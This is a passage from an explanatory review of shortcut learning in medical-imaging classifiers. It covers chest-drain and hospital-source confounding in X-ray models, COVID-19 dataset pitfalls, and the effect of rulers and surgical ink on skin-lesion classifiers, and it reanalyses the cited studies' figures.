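Rueckel and colleagues also tried to reduce the shortcut during training. Experts and supervised medical students traced the edge of the collapsed lung on the training images, so that the network had to learn where the pneumothorax was as well as whether there was one. They developed the algorithms with Siemens Healthineers as internal prototypes, not products. One prototype had outlines for 47% of its positive training images, and the final one had them for all:

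| | AUC with drain | AUC without drain |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of positives outlined | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| All positives outlined | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The difference between drained and undrained cases was no longer statistically significant for collapses larger than 1 cm, but it was still significant for the smallest ones. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that it persisted there because annotators could not outline the tiniest collapses, which were therefore left out of training.

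The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The final prototype was also trained on images from other clinics, which made up 58% of its training images, and it no longer used positives identified only by a program reading reports. Better labels or a different mix of patients could have helped too. Nobody trained the final version on the same images without outlines, so the effect of each change is unknown.

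A small pneumothorax may persist around a drain without being visible on the X-ray. In any test that uses patients with drains as controls, some controls may therefore have had a pneumothorax, and some apparent false alarms may have been correct.

### A commercial product that learned to recognise drains

Evidence on marketed software is scarce, but Seah, Tang and colleagues tested the commercial program Annalise CXR for this problem in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). They used 2,557 X-ray studies from an Australian radiology company and the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Three chest radiologists labelled each study for pneumothorax and drains, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and CT reports where available.

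The program's AUC for simple pneumothorax, meaning one without tension, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among studies without a drain. The undrained group included 65 simple pneumothoraces, and the 95% interval for its AUC ran from 0.979 to 0.992. These data therefore rule out a drop like the 0.17 in the copy of CheXNet. For tension pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains. Of the 49 tension cases, 39 had no drain, so the undrained result includes many of the patients in most urgent need.

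The main difference in training was the labels. CheXNet learned 14 findings, none of them drains, while Annalise CXR learned 124, including chest drains. If some training images show a drain without a pneumothorax, or the reverse, a network that must report the two separately makes an error whenever it confuses them. Seah and colleagues credit this comprehensive labelling for the result. As evidence, they point to patients who were not upright, the only one of their four subgroups without a label in training. It had the largest drop, to 0.968. They call this evidence circumstantial, and the drop could also have occurred because a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

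The study doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either, because Seah and colleagues did not compare the program with a version trained without drain labels. The program may do well on undrained patients simply because it is good at finding pneumothorax. They also don't report how many training images showed a drain without a pneumothorax, or a pneumothorax without a drain. The test images came from the same population as the training images, which usually makes a test easier. Annalise.ai funded the work and most of the authors worked for it, though Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no interests.

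To measure performance without drains, Seah and colleagues removed every study with a drain, including the controls. The result shows that the program can find an untreated pneumothorax among patients without drains, but not how it ranks an untreated pneumothorax against a healthy lung with a drain. Their counts imply that about 180 studies had a drain but no simple pneumothorax. Pairs of an undrained case and a drained control make up only 3% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUC of 0.981, so a poor result on them could go unnoticed.

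### A shortcut despite 25% conflicting examples

Kina and Petersen built a training set with a known number of images that contradicted the drain shortcut. They selected 2,307 CheXpert images so that 75% of those with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax did not. The other quarter, about 577 images, contradicted the shortcut. The images are real, although the demonstration is constructed and a classifier supplied the drain labels.

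A standard network still learned the shortcut. Its AUC was 0.995 on test cases where drain and disease agreed and 0.23 on cases where they conflicted. Kina and Petersen trained a network on 8,460 images from SIIM-ACR, another pneumothorax dataset, with the same proportions. Its AUCs were 0.991 and 0.50, so it did no better than chance on conflicting cases even though its training data contained about 2,100 of them.

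Kina and Petersen explain this through the probabilities the network learns. If the two classes are equally large, 75% of the drained patients in training have a pneumothorax, and 25% of the undrained ones do. A network that outputs accurate probabilities for such data should score a drained patient higher than an undrained one whose lungs look the same. On this view, the network has learned the training data correctly, and the problem arises when its scores are used to find disease in patients for whom the drain is misleading.

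Their remedy is to adjust the scores as though pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Let *r* be the original score, *p* the share of the patient's drain group that had a pneumothorax in training, and *t* the common share chosen for both groups. The new score is:

*r*′ = *a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + *b* × (1 − *r*))

with *a* = *t* / *p* and *b* = (1 − *t*) / (1 − *p*). The choice of *t* makes no difference to the ranking.

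In this example, *t* is 0.5 and the network ranks two patients wrongly. One is healthy, has a drain and scores 0.6. The other has a pneumothorax, has no drain and scores 0.4. For the patient with the drain, *p* is 0.75, so *a* is 2/3, *b* is 2 and the new score is 0.33. For the patient without one, *p* is 0.25, so *a* is 2, *b* is 2/3 and the new score is 0.67. The patient with the pneumothorax now ranks higher.

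The formula assumes that the original scores are accurate probabilities within each group, but neural networks' scores often are not. Kina and Petersen therefore used validation images to fit separate correction curves for patients with and without drains, weighting the images so that both classes counted equally. The AUC on conflicting cases rose from 0.23 to 0.73. They conclude that the network had learned to detect signs of pneumothorax, but that its final step gave too much weight to the drain.

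The correction lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where drain and disease agree, because the drain no longer helps. Kina and Petersen repeated the experiment with two foundation models, large networks trained in advance on other images, and trained only a small final part for this task. After recalibration, these models scored 0.87 and 0.89 on conflicting cases but only 0.76 and 0.73 on agreeing ones. The correction had apparently gone too far and turned the drain into evidence against a pneumothorax.

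It also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so a person or a second program has to check every X-ray. If the healthy patient in the example were wrongly recorded as having no drain, the formula would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.82 when it should have lowered it to 0.33. Detectors tend to miss faint drains, which would cause this error.

### Why the gap for MedCLIP is small

MedCLIP is a model that learned from chest X-rays together with their reports. Pedersen and colleagues left its image network unchanged and used NIH-CXR14 to train simple classifiers on its output. The AUC was 0.840 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.812 for those without. These results look harmless compared with an AUC of 0.23. The difference of 0.028 is small, though probably more than chance, since the test included 973 undrained pneumothoraces.

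The two studies appear to measure different things. Pedersen and colleagues seem to have compared drained cases with drained controls, and undrained cases with undrained controls. Their overall AUC of 0.839 supports this reading, because if the drained and undrained cases had shared controls, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.83.

Suppose a classifier adds a fixed bonus to the score of any X-ray with a drain. The scores of all drained patients rise by the same amount, so the ranking within the drained and undrained groups doesn't change, and both AUCs stay the same however large the bonus is. Only a comparison across the groups, such as Kina and Petersen's conflicting cases or the Munich group's undrained cases against drained controls, would reveal the bonus.

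The small gap therefore shows that the MedCLIP classifier finds pneumothorax about equally well within each group, but not whether it would rank a healthy patient with a drain above an untreated patient. The four-cell counts show that the same test set could be used for this comparison, but someone would first have to check the controls' drain labels by hand.

Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut elsewhere. They measured how far the predictions were from 0.5 at successive stages of the network. In the late stages, predictions for healthy patients were further from 0.5 when the detector had found a drain. This measure doesn't show whether a prediction was above or below 0.5, so a drain could have made the classifier either more or less likely to report a pneumothorax.

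### Counterexamples without labels

The NIH archive contained many counterexamples. Its official test set has more than 500 pneumothoraces without a drain even on the lowest estimate, and the training images probably include a similar number. The number of images showing a drain but no pneumothorax is uncertain, but it probably runs into the thousands in the test set alone. Twenty pneumothoraces without a drain would have been enough to reveal a gap as large as 0.94 versus 0.77.

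Nobody could select X-rays by whether they showed a drain, because the NIH dataset's labels did not record drains. CheXpert's labels don't either. Murali and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both had to build drain detectors before they could study the shortcut. The NIH images became public in 2017, and the gap came to light in 2019, when a radiologist looked at the missed cases and noticed that drains were absent from them.

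## Hospital markers and image source in chest X-rays

The hospital an X-ray came from is an easier cue to audit than a chest drain. A drain visible in an image can go unrecorded for years, but a developer who combines two archives knows which one each image came from, and can fill in the four-cell table without annotators or a detector. The hospital is also easy for a network to detect, because hospitals use different scanners and mark their images in different ways. When one hospital has many more cases of a disease than another, a network can raise its score by recognising where an image came from.

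### Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained research networks on real hospital X-rays to detect pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. They combined the 112,120 images of NIH-CXR14 with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About a third of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images:

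| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 |

The rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" is wrong for 29,234 of these images, or 19%. These counterexamples are 1,353 NIH images with pneumonia and 27,881 Mount Sinai images without it, so there are a substantial number of both kinds.

The rule still finds 91% of the pneumonias and rules out 80% of the other images, for an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues got almost the same figure, 0.861, when they ranked their test images only by each hospital's pneumonia rate. They added this check after an external review of their analysis.

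The counts depend on the accuracy of the pneumonia labels, which a program assigned at Mount Sinai from the text of radiology reports. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the program's error rates on 122 reports that people had also labelled. The program correctly labelled 34 of the 41 reports with pneumonia and 74 of the 81 without it. Correcting for these error rates changes the estimated share of pneumonia cases from 34.2% to 34.5%. Missed pneumonias and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the Mount Sinai totals are about right even though thousands of individual labels are probably wrong.

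The NIH pneumonia labels are less certain. A different program assigned them, and pneumonia is so rare in that collection that a false-positive rate of 1% would account for about 1,100 of the 1,353 cases. A radiologist should check these images before anyone relies on this cell, which is feasible for 1,353 images.

Mount Sinai's labelling program also used a looser standard for pneumonia than the NIH's, marking an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The gap in pneumonia rates between 34% and 1% therefore reflects both different labelling and sicker patients. Training rewards a network for predicting the label, whatever the reason an image received it.

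### How a network can tell the hospital

Zech and colleagues tested whether a separate neural network could learn to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. On held-out images, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, more than 99.9% for each. It also correctly identified 737 of 771 images from Indiana University's hospital network.

Small metal markers gave the network strong evidence of which hospital an X-ray came from. Radiology technicians place them on the patient so that a corner of the picture shows which side is left or right, and each hospital has its own style. Covering the markers probably wouldn't be enough to hide the source. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and measured how strongly each region pointed to the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 did so with at least 95% certainty, and no image had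 fewer than 21 such regions. The regions aren't fully independent, because a network's late layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, but the result suggests that traces of the scanner or the image processing run through most of the X-ray. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), which examines the four largest open chest X-ray collections its authors could find, also identifies man-made artefacts as an obvious reason for bias.

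Such traces can also appear within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues looked at the images by hand and traced the result to the X-ray machines. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text.

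Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. From these rates and the number of images in each department, the table is approximately:

| | Inpatient ward | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 11,850 | 730 |
| No pneumonia | 16,990 | 1,500 |

Counterexamples to the rule "ward means pneumonia" make up 57% of the images, and the rule's AUC is 0.51, barely better than chance. A network could identify the ward perfectly and still gain almost nothing for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia networks used this cue. The cue would become dangerous at a hospital where one department had most of the cases, and a developer who recorded only each image's hospital would not see it in the table.

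### Scoring each hospital separately

Zech and colleagues trained three pneumonia networks, one on each hospital's images and one on both. They held out a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing and used all 3,807 Indiana images as an outside test. The AUCs were:

| Training images | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
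| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The pooled score uses the same predictions on the same images, so the discrepancy is visible without data from a third hospital. It is also too large to be due to chance. The test sets contain thousands of pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and roughly 270 from the NIH, and the 95% intervals for the separate hospital scores extend only to 0.814 and 0.762.

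The pooled AUC is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. If the test images have the same proportions as the full data, both images come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of the positive–negative pairs and from the NIH in 6.8%. In the other 74.8%, the two images come from different hospitals. With *x* as the share of those mixed pairs that the network ranks correctly:

0.931 = 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.748 × *x*

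This gives *x* = 0.98, meaning the network ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly, far more than when both images came from one hospital. In nearly all mixed pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

Some of that advantage would exist without a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that Mount Sinai has more pneumonia, because it never saw images from another hospital. It still scored 0.862 on the pooled images, which by the same calculation means that it ranked 89% of the mixed pairs correctly. Pneumonia may have been easier to see in the sicker Mount Sinai patients, or the network may have responded to other signs of serious illness. The rise from 89% to 98% is therefore a better measure of the effect of training on both hospitals. That training did not meaningfully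 improve the AUC within either hospital, which went from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at the NIH.

The Indiana result is harder to interpret. Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which was statistically significant. But the Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval for the lower score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on both hospitals also scored higher there than either network trained on one hospital. The drop therefore shows that 0.931 overestimated how well the network would do in Indiana, not that combining the hospitals made it worse for patients there.

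A network's score can also drop at an outside hospital without a hospital shortcut. The network trained on NIH images fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained on Mount Sinai images fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Each was trained on images from only one hospital, so the hospital did not vary in training. Differences in patients, scanners or labels could have caused these drops. Comparing a network's pooled score with its separate scores for each hospital avoids much of this ambiguity, because the network and the images stay the same.

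Separate AUCs for each hospital don't show how many pneumonias the network would miss at each one if both used the same threshold. It could miss many at NIH because it gives images from there low pneumonia probabilities. In the combined data, a threshold that finds 95% of all pneumonias misses about 793. If all of these were NIH cases, the network would miss 59% of that hospital's pneumonias while its overall sensitivity remained 95%. The actual number of missed NIH cases is unknown because Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to reach 95% sensitivity. Developers should also report each hospital's sensitivity and specificity at the single threshold doctors will use.

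Other pairs of hospitals show similar problems. In *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) combined four public chest X-ray collections in different ways for nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a network trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the group it handles worst) than one trained on a single hospital, even though the tests covered both hospitals. Compton and Zhang attribute this to the correlation that merging the data creates between disease and hospital. Most settings did not show this drop, so the risk is worth checking when adding a second hospital but does not justify always training on one.

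### What happens as the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverge

Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in much more than their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts from the same archives. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals changed, so the researchers could test whether the effect grew as the difference in rates grew. The experiment is a constructed demonstration with real X-rays.

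In the table, the conflicting positives are the pneumonias at the hospital with the lower rate. In the balanced cohort the hospital says nothing about the disease, so the figure is simply the number at either hospital. The AUC from hospital alone follows from the cohort sizes, and the other AUCs are the ones Zech and colleagues measured:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Conflicting positives | AUC from hospital alone | Held-out AUC | Indiana AUC |
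|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 100 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 10 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 100 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 10 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The AUC on held-out images rose as the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate. With equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on held-out images. When Mount Sinai's rate was nine times the NIH's, the held-out AUC was 0.21 higher than the Indiana AUC, and at 99 times it was 0.26 higher. When the NIH's rate was higher by the same factors, the differences were 0.10 and 0.17.

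Most of the change came with the first step, from equal pneumonia rates to a ninefold difference. At that point the cohort still had 100 conflicting positives, about 70 of them in the training set after the usual split. It also had 9,100 conflicting negatives, patients without pneumonia at the hospital with the higher rate. That number varied little across the experiment, from 9,500 in the balanced cohort to 9,010 in the most extreme ones. The network still used the hospital to predict pneumonia, despite thousands of counterexamples of this kind.

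Kina and Petersen's explanation for drains also applies here. In the cohort where 9% of Mount Sinai images and 1% of NIH images show pneumonia, a Mount Sinai image is nine times as likely to show pneumonia, and accurate probabilities reflect that difference. The 9,100 Mount Sinai images without pneumonia contradict only the extreme rule that every Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia.

The number of remaining counterexamples also limits what a developer can measure. About 20 of the 100 conflicting positives would end up in the test set, enough to detect a large gap in performance. With ten conflicting positives, only about two would, which is too few for a useful AUC. A developer could still compare the pooled AUC with the AUC at the other hospital, where about 200 test cases remain. Zech and colleagues published only the pooled results for these cohorts.

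The evidence that the shortcut raised the held-out score is stronger than the evidence that it lowered performance in Indiana. The models trained on the four unequal cohorts all scored lower in Indiana than the model trained on the balanced cohort, but every Indiana score depends on the same 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the lowest-scoring cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. Zech and colleagues compared each model's held-out score with its Indiana score, but did not compare the Indiana scores with each other.

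A drop in Indiana would also need explaining. Like the fixed drain bonus in the MedCLIP example, a fixed bonus for one hospital's images would leave the ranking within any other hospital unchanged. To cause a drop, the bonus would have to vary among the Indiana images, perhaps because some look more like Mount Sinai's X-rays than others. This is plausible, since the hospital-naming network misclassified 34 of the 771 Indiana images as another hospital's. The cases themselves might also explain why the cohorts with most cases at Mount Sinai did worst in Indiana. Moving cases to Mount Sinai replaced NIH pneumonias with those of sicker inpatients under looser labels, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

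### COVID-19 collections without counterexamples

When COVID-19 appeared, few X-rays of patients with the disease were public. Many developers took those they could find and added X-rays without COVID-19 from an older archive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach to see what networks learn from such data. Their positives were 408 images from a collection on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Its images came from scientific publications and assorted web pages. The negatives were the NIH-CXR14 images:

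| | GitHub collection | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 408 | 0 |
| No COVID-19 | 0 | 112,120 |

Neither conflicting cell contains any images, so the collection an image comes from fully determines its label, and a rule that only identifies the collection has an AUC of 1. In a 2021 news item from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and explains that it lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

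The check that worked for Mount Sinai and the NIH is impossible here because neither source has both positives and negatives, so an AUC can't be calculated within either one. The held-out images have the same gap, so DeGrave and colleagues used other data. They took 1,596 COVID-19 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 96,270 images without COVID-19 from PadChest, both from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

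The networks did very well on held-out images from the first pair of sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, so "half" presumably means half of the AUC above 0.5. An AUC close to 1 would then fall to roughly 0.75.

They also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first pair. They had expected fewer problems because the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and were published by a shared research team, but performance again fell sharply. The drop is less surprising given that every Spanish positive came from the COVID-19 collection and every negative from PadChest, which left the conflicting cells of the four-cell table empty here too. PadChest came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, in different years.

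A drop at new hospitals could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning irrelevant details, had the same drop. The labels could also have meant different things in the two sets of images. Images in publications tend to show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

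### What the COVID-19 networks used

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the GitHub collection. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which networks for detecting COVID-19 in unprocessed X-rays similarly focused on the lung area in only a few cases.

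DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, because a highlighted marker doesn't prove that a network depends on it. They measured the change in the predicted odds, the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19. The odds fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect as the marker on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

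DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test on the patients' position. In the COVID-19-positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to such cues but not how much the cues mattered on average.

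DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the images. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Because the generator changed several things at once, this doesn't show which changes caused the switch. The results do suggest that the classifiers had learned something about the lungs along with the shortcuts.

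The Spanish test may have been too easy, because some differences between positives and negatives, including the patient's position, existed in both pairs of sources. A network can also tell whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back, and this ability carried over to new hospitals. If COVID-19 patients everywhere get one of these views more often, a shortcut based on the view will still work in a test at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about portable scanners, which hospitals use for their sickest patients. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They didn't measure that share directly, and the conclusion depends on how much of the remaining performance they attribute to these shared cues.

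### From replicas to hospitals

The networks in this audit were replicas. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that researchers usually published instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks, so the Washington team designed a representative network and trained hundreds of variants. The findings therefore apply to a common way of building COVID-19 detectors, but a particular published network might have behaved differently.

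DeGrave and colleagues list COVID-Net among the published systems whose training data allowed nearly worst-case confounding. According to the Allen School, several hospitals deployed it, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such systems was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. COVID-Net was very influential among researchers. *Mapping COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research in Medical Imaging* puts it at the top of its list of papers in the field, with 3,605 citations.

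### Did any source contain both classes?

The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of them can show COVID-19, and the archive cannot provide examples of the disease without the cue. The GitHub collection was more useful because it also held images of patients without COVID-19.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated the early pandemic by combining 2,597 NIH images with 535 from the GitHub collection. They trained a classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, an existing network trained on medical images. The correlation between image source and COVID-19 was one-sided rather than complete, because the training data included GitHub images without COVID-19 but no NIH images with it.

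Their classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 88.6% on the test images. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it, so it must have found about 90% of the real cases. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily have missed the false alarms.

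Kauffmann and colleagues traced the problem to PubMedCLIP, which treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had text on them. Many GitHub images without COVID-19 presumably also had text, but these counterexamples did not prevent the shortcut. A few hundred images from a source with both classes were still enough to expose it. There were no COVID-19 images from the NIH, so nobody could measure how many cases the classifier would miss in NIH X-rays.

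DeGrave and colleagues took only positives from the GitHub collection to reproduce what others had done. The collection may have contained fewer negatives in 2020 than when Kauffmann and colleagues used it. Even a few dozen negatives would have let a developer check whether a classifier labelled everything from GitHub as COVID-19.

### Later collections and recent studies

Some later collections do contain both classes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to separate COVID-19 images from others by a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network does better or worse than chance, the property could serve as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists. It found neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals: one from a single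 hospital system, one called MIDRC and one from BIMCV, the Spanish project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positives. The result suggests that careful collection helps, but it covers only the properties the study tested. A classifier could still use side markers to predict the diagnosis in a collection that passed these tests.

In 2026, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* still combined four public collections, including NIH-CXR14 and the GitHub collection, to train a classifier to distinguish COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia and from normal lungs. The NIH images can't have included any COVID-19 cases. The paper also reports that some collections lacked patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may have appeared in both training and validation. That can raise the score even without a source shortcut.

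*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, warns about the same problem. It cites a systematic review that found many poorly documented "remix" datasets, which combine earlier collections, and frequent mixing of classes across sources. Developers who use a remix may no longer know which hospital each image came from. Auditing the hospital cue is then as hard as auditing chest drains, because someone has to identify the cue in each image before counting counterexamples.

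*Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection*, a 2026 study of CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), shows a better practice. It combined several public datasets, but one of them contained normal scans as well as scans of COVID-19 and other pneumonia. The method could still distinguish both diseases from normal scans within that dataset, where the source could not help. Some of the other diseases had no matching normal scans, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out source bias.

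### Could the training data have exposed the shortcut?

The Mount Sinai and NIH archives contained 29,234 counterexamples to the hospital shortcut for pneumonia: Mount Sinai images without pneumonia and NIH images with it. The test set had enough of both kinds, and the developers knew which hospital each image came from, so calculating a separate AUC for each hospital was enough to reveal the shortcut. The network used the hospital to predict pneumonia even though its training data included these counterexamples.

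The COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues reproduced contained no counterexamples. A developer could have counted all the images and held out any share of them without finding the problem. Only the two zeros in the table revealed it, and they were visible before anyone trained a network. Negatives from the GitHub collection could have filled one of those cells, but the other required images of COVID-19 patients from hospitals that also supplied negatives.

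## Rulers, ink and coloured patches in skin images

Dermatologists usually add the rulers and ink seen in skin photographs on purpose, by laying a ruler beside a mole or drawing on the skin around it, whereas a hospital's scanners leave traces in its X-rays unintentionally. Some public images also show a coloured patch next to the lesion (a mole or any other abnormal area of skin). If clinicians mostly measure or mark the lesions that worry them, a ruler or an ink line indicates which lesions they found suspicious, and a network can learn to use it.

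### The ruler in the Stanford photographs

Doctors measure moles because diameter is on a common checklist for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, along with asymmetry, irregular borders and varied colour. Sudden changes in an existing mole are also an early sign. Moles are often hard to measure because they are small and irregular, so dermatologists commonly place a ruler under the mole and photograph them together, as *Graph clustering, variational image segmentation methods and Hough transform scale detection* (2016) explains. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, add that doctors often want to show a lesion's size once they have diagnosed it as cancer.

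Routine care should therefore produce both kinds of counterexample. Doctors may include a ruler every time they photograph a harmless mole they are monitoring for years, and they may photograph a melanoma without one.

The best-known ruler story concerns a research network that a Stanford team trained on 129,450 clinical images of 2,032 diseases. In tests on images with biopsy-proven diagnoses, it did as well as 21 dermatologists at telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from ordinary moles. The story goes back to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a 2018 letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues. Three of the five people who wrote it had worked on the network. Researchers usually cite the letter for the claim that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph showed a ruler, because rulers were more common beside malignant lesions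 in the data. The letter's abstract discusses whether such tools are accurate and work across a range of diagnostic situations, but doesn't mention rulers.

Many retellings go further than the limited claim supports. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a skin-cancer network that was actually looking for a ruler, and others say that the Stanford team had accidentally built a ruler detector. A network that only detected rulers couldn't rank two lesions when neither photograph showed a ruler. It also couldn't sort lesions into nine disease groups, another task on which the team compared the network with dermatologists. The team published saliency maps for nine example images, and these mostly highlighted the lesions. Nine images can't rule out some influence from rulers, but they are hard to explain if the network ignored the skin.

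The ruler may also have been less useful than the retellings imply in the two tests that compared cancers with benign lesions. All the lesions in those tests had biopsy results, so a doctor had presumably found even the benign ones suspicious. If doctors measure lesions that they find suspicious, rulers should be fairly common beside those benign lesions too.

Someone with access to the images could test whether the network relied on rulers by marking which images show one and comparing the network's scores for benign lesions with and without a ruler. Neither the letter's abstract nor the retellings give the number of benign lesions with rulers or malignant lesions without them.

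### Surgical ink and a marketed program

Researchers in Heidelberg, Germany, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a melanoma classifier from FotoFinder Systems that is approved for the European market. It works on dermoscopic images, close-up photographs that a doctor takes through a magnifying instrument.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple ink that surgeons use to draw on skin. The lesions were 107 nevi (ordinary moles) and 23 melanomas. The researchers then made a third set of images by cropping out the ink. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

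| | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and the 95% intervals for the two figures are far apart. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the blue marks. Sensitivity rose slightly because the classifier detected one more melanoma, which could easily be chance.

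The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Every lesion in the marked set had ink, so a similar score bonus for all of them, like the drain bonus in the MedCLIP example, would push many nevi over the threshold but barely change the ranking. In a clinic, only some lesions have ink, so an inked nevus could rank above a melanoma without ink. The AUC of 0.922 doesn't measure how often that would happen, but the researchers could find out by comparing their existing scores for the 107 marked nevi and the 23 unmarked melanomas.

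The program flagged only three nevi in the cropped images, compared with 17 in the images that never had ink, so cropping did more than remove the effect of the ink. Something else around the lesions may have raised some scores, or the program may work better when the lesion fills more of the picture. The rise from 17 without ink to 58 with it is therefore the right measure of the ink's effect, because comparing 58 with three would also include the effect of cropping.

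How much harm this causes depends on when doctors use the program. If a surgeon has already decided to remove a mole and marked it for the operation, a false alarm changes little. If a doctor marks several moles and then uses the program to choose which ones to remove, the patient could have healthy moles removed.

### Scale bars from different makers

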